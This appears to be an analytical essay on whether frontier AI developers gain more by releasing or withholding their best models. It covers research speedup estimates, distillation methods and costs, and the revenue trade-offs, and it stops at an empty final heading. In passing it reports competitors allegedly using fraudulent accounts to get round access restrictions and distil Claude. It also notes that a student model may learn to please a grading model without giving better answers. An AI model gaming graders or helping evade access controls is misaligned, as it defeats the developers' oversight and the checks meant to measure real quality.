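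Before METR's assessment, Ryan Greenblatt explained much of the difference between the speedup for individual employees and for the company. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considers what would happen if AI were as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast. If compute for experiments didn't increase, research on algorithms would be about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, whose size doesn't depend on how fast researchers work. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast.

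By the same calculation, if employees really worked twelve times as fast, overall progress would be about three times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and the range he finds plausible gives an overall speedup of 1.7 to 4.1 times. On his central figures, employees would need to work a little over five times as fast for overall progress to double. The twelvefold reports therefore conflict less with METR's twofold estimate than they seem to, but they still look too high by a factor of two or more.

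Part of that remaining difference may come from how people interpret the question. Suppose an agent charts a project's dependencies in an hour, and a researcher would have needed 12 hours. The researcher can truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up on that task. But if nobody would have spent more than half an hour on such a chart without AI, the hour was a poor use of the researcher's time. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. He guessed about 1.55 times for Mythos Preview, while the median answer in Anthropic's survey was 4 times.

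METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even careful respondents can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned open-source developers to work with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. Such trials have since become harder to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

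Kwa (2026) bases an estimate on the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic rather than on asking people. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If coding and other work can partly replace each other, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily they replace each other. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have sped it up enormously to produce eight times as much code, which frees many hours for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speedup from AI explains the same rise in code.

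Some of the extra code is padding. In METR's trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code for a given task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code for a given task is now 1.83 times as long, a rough central figure, then true output rose about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping more with unimportant code, and gets a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, though not all colleagues at METR accept the reasoning.

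Putting the unadjusted figure of 2.83 into Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic's algorithmic research sped up by a factor of 1.77. Overall progress, which also depends on larger training runs, would have been about 1.5 times as fast. These figures are for the second quarter of 2026, before the models that the October polls asked about, so they fit reasonably well with METR's later estimate of a doubling. They also show why a developer would be wrong to allocate compute based on staff enthusiasm. Tokens that make an engineer 12 times as fast may speed up the next model's arrival by much less, unless the company also has the chips to test the engineer's work.

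### Does a small lead become a decisive one?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, a developer has a reason to put compute into research well before research pays better than sales, since falling slightly behind could mean never catching up.

The growth model supports this only if progress accelerates. Suppose one developer stays six months ahead of another on the same path. Six months is half of the first doubling time, so the leader's algorithms are initially about 1.4 times as efficient as the other developer's. In the accelerating case, the fifth doubling takes six months, so by then the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient. In the slowing case, the fifth doubling takes two years, and the advantage shrinks to about 1.2 times.

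Even in the accelerating case, the gap takes more than three years to grow from 1.4 times to 2 times. It becomes overwhelming only if the acceleration continues for several more doublings without hitting a ceiling or a shortage of experiments. Estimates of the loop strength so far include values both below and above 1, so a developer that bet its business on a runaway lead would be relying on a poorly measured number.

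A follower can also move faster than the leader did, because it needn't repeat the failed experiments. If rivals learn of each discovery within three months, discoveries alone can't put the leader more than about three months ahead, though those months are worth more when progress is fast. Anthropic appears to take this possibility seriously. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions to METR's assessment by writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Such secrecy can slow imitation, but researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and rivals with similar agents may find the same ideas independently.

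A rival with more chips can make up for worse models. By Epoch's central estimates, OpenAI had about 1.4 times Anthropic's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. Under Greenblatt's formula, OpenAI's research would have moved about 17% faster if both companies had used the same share of capacity for experiments and had equally productive staff. Anthropic could have offset this if its AI-assisted researchers had been about 1.3 times as productive as OpenAI's.

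Full automation would increase the disadvantage of having fewer chips. OpenAI could then use its extra chips to run more automated researchers as well as more experiments, and its research would move about 42% faster. To keep up, Anthropic's models would have to do almost 1.9 times as much research per chip. Automation may therefore erode the advantage of a company with excellent staff but fewer chips, since its rivals can get something close to research labour by buying more computing power.

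The leader can also buy more chips if it has the money. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more compute and data. Selling its best model strengthens this loop but leaves the developer fewer chips for research. If it stops selling that model, it must either turn its research lead into a decisive advantage before rivals with paying customers can outspend it, or sell another product in the meantime.

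## How can a smaller distilled model serve the public in place of the one kept back?

A developer can keep its best model for research and sell a smaller one that has learned from it, since distilling a model doesn't require releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In February 2026 remarks reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said a company needs the frontier model before it can distil it into a small one.

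### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a training text reads "She parked the car". Ordinary training teaches the student only that "car" was the right word. A good teacher would also give "van" a small chance and "carrot" almost none, and the student can learn from those small probabilities too. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked out a general way to do this. They calculate each token's probability as:

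p = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

Here z is the token's logit and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities. If the teacher's logits are 10 for "car", 6 for "van" and 2 for "carrot", and we ignore all other words, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | car | van | carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

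At a temperature of 1, the difference between "van" and "carrot" is so small in absolute terms that it hardly affects training. At 4 the student can learn from it. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = w × T² × (−Σ p log q) + (1 − w) × (−log q₁)

The teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T are p and q, and q₁ is the student's probability for the correct token at a temperature of 1. The first part of the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, and the second when the student is certain of the correct answer. The weight w balances the two, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the second part a low weight. A higher temperature weakens the first part's effect on training by a factor of about T², so they multiply that part by T² to keep the balance steady. After training, the student runs at a temperature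 of 1.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's outputs reduced its errors to 74. In another test, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. Once one setting was corrected after training, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

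The speech recognition experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" involves a tradeoff that companies also face, between accuracy and the compute needed to serve users. Averaging the predictions of ten models raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%, but running ten models for every user takes ten times as much compute. A single student model trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%, preserving more than 80% of the improvement with a tenth of the compute.

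The best temperature depends on the student. In the digit experiments, a fairly large student learned about equally well at any temperature above 8, while a tiny one learned best at 2.5 to 4, probably because it was too small to learn the teacher's finer distinctions. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, found that a temperature of 1 worked best. The next word of a text is usually much less certain than the identity of a digit, so the teacher's probabilities may already be spread out enough.

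### Learning from the teacher's text and corrections

A developer can also have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as ordinary text, usually after filtering them. For a programming problem, the teacher writes several solutions, and the developer runs them and keeps those that pass its tests. Patel and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute because the developer discards many of the tokens. Where no automatic test exists, a strong model can grade the answers instead.

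A student model trained only on good answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher model calculates the probability it would have given every possible token at each point in an attempt, and training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student drops a minus sign in the third line of a calculation, it gets a correction at that line instead of a single score for the whole answer.

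Normally the student writes new attempts throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared this with training on student attempts collected in advance. Writing new attempts during training was often unnecessary and could make results worse when the teacher and student were a poor match. The paper suggests checking how much the two models' predictions overlap before choosing a method.

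The methods require different kinds of access to the teacher:

| Method | What the student learns from | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for each token of a training text | The teacher's output probabilities |
| Training on the teacher's text | Answers, with or without the reasoning behind them | Text only |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote | The teacher's output probabilities for text the trainer supplies |
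| Grading | The teacher's scores or preferences between answers | Text only |

Distillation doesn't require copying the teacher's parameters into the student. But companies that sell hosted models rarely give customers full output probabilities, so an outsider mostly has to work with text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists one workaround, a method called OmniOPD that does on-policy distillation without the teacher's logits. A developer distilling its own model has the full probabilities. It can also give both models the same vocabulary of tokens, which makes their probabilities easy to compare.

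A developer can also see its teacher model's full reasoning, while OpenAI's customers, for example, see only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much this matters. The company trained one copy of a pre-trained student model on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what an ordinary user would see. After the first stage of training, the copy trained on exact reasoning generally scored better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after a further stage of reinforcement learning, that copy led only when it could use the most computation tested. With less computation, the copy trained on summaries did better. The experiment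 covered only cybersecurity.

### How much ability survives

A distilled model can nearly match the original on some tests and fall far behind on others, so the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is only partly right that distillation transfers capabilities "with minimal performance loss". DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 shows both results. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, and used no reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

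| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37bn | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32bn student | 32bn | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14bn student | 14bn | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7bn student | 7bn | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
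| 1.5bn student | 1.5bn | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only 57% on programming. When a test is easy for the teacher, a much weaker student can score nearly as well, so a developer that reports only such tests will make its student look better than it is. Students also tend to lose factual knowledge, since fewer parameters can store fewer facts. This may partly explain why even the 32-billion-parameter student scored more than nine points below R1 on graduate science.

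R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the largest student in the table needs much less memory than R1 but almost as much arithmetic. The 14-billion-parameter student needs about 38% of R1's arithmetic and reaches 87% of R1's score on the harder mathematics test.

DeepSeek also tried to train a 32-billion-parameter model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 47% on the harder mathematics test, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The large model had apparently learned ways of reasoning that the small one didn't learn through reinforcement learning in the time available, though more training might have narrowed the gap.

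Alibaba reported a similar result for its Qwen3 models in May 2025. An 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teachers' text scored 55% on the same test. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and used 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation, starting from the same 55%, raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 chip-hours, or about $3,600 at $2 per chip-hour. Neither chip-hour figure appears to include the compute used to create the teachers.

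Neither company's report covers the day-long agent tasks that developers' best models now do, and a student may fall much further behind its teacher on those. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish about 90% of such tasks, while a student that gets 99% right will finish only about 37%. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, but a student that looks almost as good on short questions could still be far less useful for long tasks.

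A student model can inherit its teacher's faults along with its abilities. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student will take on its teacher's biases even if the text used for distillation is unbiased. According to OpenAI, safeguards don't necessarily transfer, so a developer has to test the student's behaviour separately even if it has already tested the teacher's.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

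Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on real text, where a lower loss means better predictions, and found that a student's loss follows a pattern:

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the one the student would have reached through ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The full formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%.

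A better teacher gives the student a better target, but one that is harder to imitate. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.20 and its student's loss is 0.10 higher, at 2.30. If the developer improves the teacher to 2.10 and the difference grows to 0.25, the student's loss rises to 2.35. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, so two teachers of the same size can produce different results with the same student. A developer with several models may therefore get a better student by distilling its second-best model than by distilling the one it values most for research.

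The study also compared distillation with ordinary training. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training always caught up. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had some other use. A company that would have to train a teacher to make one student should use all its compute on the student instead. But a developer that has already built a large model for its own research doesn't need to count the compute used to train it, so distilling a student from it takes relatively little extra compute.

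These experiments are a rough guide to frontier models. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters, and the students learned to predict ordinary text by matching the teacher's probabilities. A reasoning model that already has most of its general knowledge may need to learn far less from its teacher.

### What distillation costs and when it pays

A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process or write a token, and about 6 to train on one. If the teacher writes all the training text, the one-off cost is:

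operations = 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens written + 6 × student's parameters × tokens trained on

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the compute it needs depends on those active parameters. Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens to train an already pre-trained student with 100 billion active parameters. Writing the tokens takes 2 × 10²² operations and training the student on them takes 6 × 10²¹, for a total of 2.6 × 10²². Serving a token with the student instead of the teacher saves 1.8 trillion operations, so the developer recovers the compute used for distillation after serving about 14 billion tokens.

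A company with a billion users would reach that number after 14 tokens per user. At $2 per chip-hour and the 25% utilisation assumed earlier for training, the whole process would cost about $58,000. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text, but even several times that amount would be trivial for a frontier developer. The table shows how the answer changes depending on which costs the developer has to pay.

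| Case | One-off operations | Tokens served to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes 10bn tokens and the developer uses them all | 2.6 × 10²² | 14 billion |
| Teacher writes 100bn tokens and the developer keeps a tenth | 2.1 × 10²³ | 114 billion |
| As in the first case, but the developer must also pre-train the student on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 trillion |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities throughout that pre-training | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 29 trillion |

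Pre-training accounts for most of the operations in the last two cases. If the teacher also has to process all the pre-training text, this takes more operations than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. In the last case, the teacher's processing takes more than three times as many operations as the student's training.

The student saves less if it needs more tokens than the teacher to do the same work. If it needs three times as many, the developer in the first case recovers the cost only after replacing about 19 billion of the teacher's tokens. If it needs ten times as many, it saves nothing. A developer should therefore compare the two models by the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts, rather than the cost of a token.

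### Gwern's case for keeping the teacher

In an argument that Willison reposted in January 2025, gwern treats generating training data as an important use of a reasoning model. The model can improve its answers by trying many approaches, but this gets expensive and the gains soon level off. A successor trained on the successful attempts can skip that search and improve the answers further with a search of its own.

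Gwern concluded that selling the expensive version might waste compute. A developer could keep training instead, and the cost of delivering a superior model might fall from 100 times today's cost to 10 times, and then to today's cost. Customers would get small, cheap models, while the intermediate ones stayed inside the company. Gwern compared this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose half-trained versions were never available for ordinary Go players to play against. Gwern was also mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a costlier version of o1, at all.

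DeepSeek's and Alibaba's results support the claim that a large model's reasoning is valuable training data. Whether it is worth more to the developer than the sales given up to produce it depends on how much data the developer needs. Ten billion output tokens would sell for $250,000 at the 2026 price of Claude Opus 5, a negligible amount to forgo. But gwern also gave the example of a problem so hard that only one attempt in 1,000 is useful. If a model had to write 10 trillion tokens to yield 10 billion good ones, the full output would sell for $250 million at the same price. In a chip shortage, the developer would then have to weigh generating training data against serving customers.

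The choice to keep a model back needn't be permanent. A developer can use the model to generate training data for a month and then sell access to it, or do both at once on different chips. The model becomes less useful for training others as soon as the developer has a better one, but customers may keep paying for it. By gwern's reasoning, a developer that finished a better model every few months might never find a good time to release one, but the income from each release would also help pay for the next model.

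The loop also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A developer can run a program or check the answer to a mathematics problem, but has no comparable test for business advice or essays. A model can grade these, but the student model may learn to score well without giving better answers. Gwern's case is therefore strongest for the subjects where developers have seen the fastest progress.

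Gwern also pointed to Google's fast, cheap Flash models as a sign that the company had a larger, unreleased teacher model. Dean has confirmed that Google distils frontier models into smaller ones, but the teacher could be a model that Google sells. A small model can also be strong without a much larger teacher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods for reasoning let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon and used those methods to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

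### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a public model distilled from an unreleased one. In April 2025 Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed their teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. Maverick has 400 billion and uses 17 billion, so it needs about a seventeenth of the arithmetic per token.

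Meta trained Maverick on both Behemoth's probabilities and the actual text, with a loss that changed the balance between them during training. By the formula above, running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's training text would have taken 5.6 times as many operations as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this computation by distilling during pre-training, apparently using probabilities that Behemoth was already calculating. It ran Behemoth separately only for text it had added for Maverick.

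Meta credited distillation with substantially improving Maverick's quality, but its announcement gives no scores for a version trained without Behemoth. Readers therefore can't tell how much of Maverick's ability came from Behemoth.

The case also does little to support the idea that Behemoth was worth more as a teacher than as a product. Meta said it wasn't releasing Behemoth yet because the model was still training. It reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but Epoch AI noted that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform the best competing models. Lockwood says on a personal website that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly. That is weak evidence, but poor performance is at least as plausible an explanation as a secret plan to keep a valuable teacher. Meta also let anyone download the parameters of Maverick,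 the student model, so it had less to gain from Maverick's low running costs than a company that sells access.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

The rumour about Claude 3.5 Opus fits gwern's argument better, but the evidence for the rumour is much weaker. Patel and colleagues argued that training data and reward signals from Opus had made Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better without making it cost much more to run, so Anthropic had little economic reason to release Opus. Because this method is applied in post-training, it would have cost far less than training Sonnet to match Opus's probabilities throughout pre-training.

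Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Patel and colleagues were writing about the "new" one. Amodei issued his denial in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but referred only to "3.5 Sonnet", which could mean either. He dated its training to nine to 12 months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits the June release. He also says the model came out 15 months after GPT-4, which again points to June.

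Read strictly, the denial doesn't cover the October version. But Amodei wrote that he was contradicting rumours, and the best-known rumour was about that version, so a reader would naturally take him to be denying it too. The claim that Anthropic distilled Sonnet from a withheld Opus therefore remains unconfirmed, and the only first-hand statement is evidence against it.

Amodei also wrote that AI companies sometimes train models that aren't ready yet or that take more than one attempt to get right, a more ordinary reason for a large model to go unreleased. If Anthropic did finish a Claude 3.5 Opus, it may not have been good enough to justify its price. Anthropic has sold several later versions of Opus, so it didn't adopt a general policy of keeping its largest models off the market.

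### What distillation does to the incentive

Selling a good student makes it much cheaper for a developer to withhold the teacher. Suppose a group of customers would pay $100 million a year to use the teacher, which would take ten units of compute, or $85 million for the student, which would take one. If the developer withholds the teacher and has no student to sell, it gives up $100 million and frees ten units for research, so withholding pays only if the research earns more than $10 million per unit. If it sells the student, it gives up only $15 million and frees nine units, so the research has to earn only about $1.7 million per unit.

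The same student makes wide release affordable. In the earlier example, a developer with 100 units of compute used 60 to serve customers and earned about $2.5 billion. If the student needed a tenth as much compute per token, and customers valued each token a fifth less, the developer would do best to use about 55 units to serve them. Customers would get roughly nine times as many tokens, revenue would rise to about $3 billion, and research and internal use would get about 45 units instead of 40.

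In that case, most of the benefit of cheaper serving goes to wider use. If customers didn't want more tokens, the student could serve everyone with six units and leave the developer 94 for research. Whether distillation leads to more public use or more research therefore depends largely on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper.

A developer can also sell both models, charging more for the teacher. Customers with hard problems may pay ten times as much per token for the teacher if the student often fails at them. Once the student is on sale, the developer has a reason to withhold the teacher only if those customers would pay less than the chips needed to run it can earn elsewhere, or if it has another concern, such as rivals distilling the teacher.

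Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations since April 2026. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public rather than a smaller student. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Both new models cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview and perform about as well or somewhat better. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether distillation contributed to the lower price.

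Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers in place of Fable 5 when Anthropic's filters flag a request about a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity or biology. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use, so most customers could use Fable 5 itself. But Anthropic didn't have enough chips to offer it without limits. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge separately for it until it had more capacity. A good distilled model that cost a tenth as much to run could have let subscribers keep most of Fable 5's abilities.

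## What does a developer gain and lose by releasing its best model?

Serving customers takes chips away from research this year, but the revenue can pay for more chips next year. Anthropic has relied heavily on that revenue. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the filing figures that thezvi quotes. It had therefore used only $9.4 billion of investors' money since its founding, although it had spent $16.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the previous 18 months alone. Revenue from customers covered most of the spending that investors' money did not.

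### Selling now to do more research later

Dogwood and Elm are two invented developers. Investors give each of them $10 billion for compute this year and another $10 billion next year. Elm sells nothing, while Dogwood uses 40% of its compute to serve its best model to paying customers. Each dollar Dogwood spends on serving compute leaves it $3 to spend on more compute after salaries, commissions and other costs.

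| | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 compute budget | $10.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Serving customers | $4.0bn | $0 |
| Research | $6.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Money from sales for next year's compute | $12.0bn | $0 |
| Year 2 compute budget | $22.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Serving customers | $8.8bn | $0 |
| Research | $13.2bn | $10.0bn |

Elm does two-thirds more research than Dogwood in the first year, but Dogwood does 32% more in the second. To match Dogwood that year, Elm would have to raise an extra $3.2 billion from investors or get 32% more research out of each dollar. A better model from its first year might make Elm's researchers that much more productive. But at the same rates, Dogwood would have $21.8 billion for research in the third year, while Elm would still have $10 billion.

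The result depends on how profitable the sales are. Dogwood can afford more research than Elm in the second year only if each dollar of serving compute leaves more than $1.67. Anthropic earned about $5.50 per dollar of serving compute in the first half of 2026 after partner fees and marketing, which is well above $1.67 even with salaries still to pay. OpenAI earned only about $1.60 in 2025, before salaries. On those figures, serving its users displaced more research than the revenue could fund a year later, though much of that compute went to people who pay nothing now and may subscribe later.

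This is an argument against selling nothing, and a weaker one against withholding only the best model. If Elm sold a distilled student that needed a tenth of the compute and brought in 85% as much money, it would have $9.6 billion for research in the first year and about $20 billion for compute in the second, putting it ahead of Dogwood in both years. But Dogwood is selling a better model, and Elm's customers could switch to it.

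### Bills that fall due whatever the use

Anthropic has cloud agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, owed "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, those three contracts would cost $25 billion to $36 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September.

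Anthropic has to pay the same amount for the chips however it uses them. It raised another $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Together with the cash it held in June, that would cover the three contracts for roughly six to eight years without any sales. But the combined sum is less than a quarter of the $900.9 billion of purchases and leases that Anthropic had committed to by 10 November, and the company also has staff to pay. Anthropic could therefore survive a period without selling its best model, but it needs a great many customers to pay for all the capacity it has ordered.

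### A few months at the top

A new model earns the most while no other model matches it. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Amodei has said that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart (reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

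A month's delay can therefore be expensive. If a model would lead its rivals for four months and earn an extra $1 billion a month during that time, releasing it a month late loses $1 billion, because the delay doesn't change when rivals release their own models. The loss is smaller if rivals can catch up only by copying the released model, because they then start later too and most of the extra income is only postponed. Other US developers have the staff and chips to catch up on their own, so delay costs more when they are the closest rivals than when the closest rival depends on copying.

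### Feedback, recruits and reputation

Users find faults that a developer's own staff miss. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer and more reliable mostly because people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

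Patel also described a kind of model that would learn on the job, as a new employee does. Copies doing different work across the economy could pool what they learned, and he thought that this alone might produce something like superintelligence. Selling such a model would also help train it, since it would learn from the work it did for customers. If the developer kept it inside the company, the model could learn only from the work of a few thousand people, most of them in software. Today's models gain much less from being on sale, since they don't update their parameters as they work.

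The effect of release on recruitment is harder to assess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice after a few candidates told them why they were going elsewhere. Amodei, who has made thousands of offers, gives evidence that reputation attracts staff, but a developer can be admired for its safety practices without releasing its best model. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission.

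### What rivals take from a released model

In February 2026, two American companies accused Chinese rivals of training on their models' answers. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to hide this, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also accused DeepSeek's employees of developing ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

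| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers from its models. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that is already set up to copy can evidently start on a new release almost immediately.

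These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It published totals and a sample prompt, but not the records. Other American developers have made similar complaints, including Google and xAI, according to Mahmood, a witness before the same House committee in April.

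The amounts also differ too much to support one conclusion about all three companies. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, it got a little over 1 billion tokens, less than the 4 billion or so needed to distill its own R1 model into a smaller one. Claude's answers could have improved MiniMax's models a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress unless the grading was unusually useful to it. DeepSeek may, however, have taken far more from OpenAI.

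A rival can also use a released model for its own research. If a model makes AI research 50% faster and its developer keeps it internal, the developer gains a 50% speed advantage over its rivals. If rivals can buy access, they speed up too, and the developer is paid for the tokens they use. The developer keeps some of its advantage over rivals with few chips, because they can't run as many copies.

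Rivals also learn from a release that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Withholding a model doesn't keep this knowledge from rivals if the developer announces the model's results, as OpenAI did with its mathematics olympiad model. The developer would have to keep the results secret too, and then it couldn't use them to impress investors or recruits.

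### How far copying closes the gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by being more efficient. Better ideas probably won't be enough, because the leaders also have good researchers and have the compute to run more experiments. Copying the leaders' ideas helps, but the leaders can copy ideas too, and they will keep improving their models during the three months a new training run might take.

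Training on a leader's answers, known as distillation, helps followers much more than the leader. Epoch thinks it can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. One open model, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques behind it. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model probably had several times fewer parameters. Followers also still have to do their own reinforcement learning. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

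A rough calculation turns that into time. If a leader's chips and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold, and a follower growing at the same rate is behind by:

months behind = 12 × ln(gap in effective compute) ÷ ln(9)

A tenfold gap in compute puts the follower 12.6 months behind. If training on the leader's answers saves the follower three-quarters of the compute, the gap falls to 2.5-fold and the delay to five months. Withholding the model would then add about seven and a half months to the leader's lead over that follower. This is an upper limit, because the follower can train on another company's model instead. The leading US companies are only a few months apart, so one of them gains little protection by withholding a model if the next best is on sale.

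### Selling with restrictions

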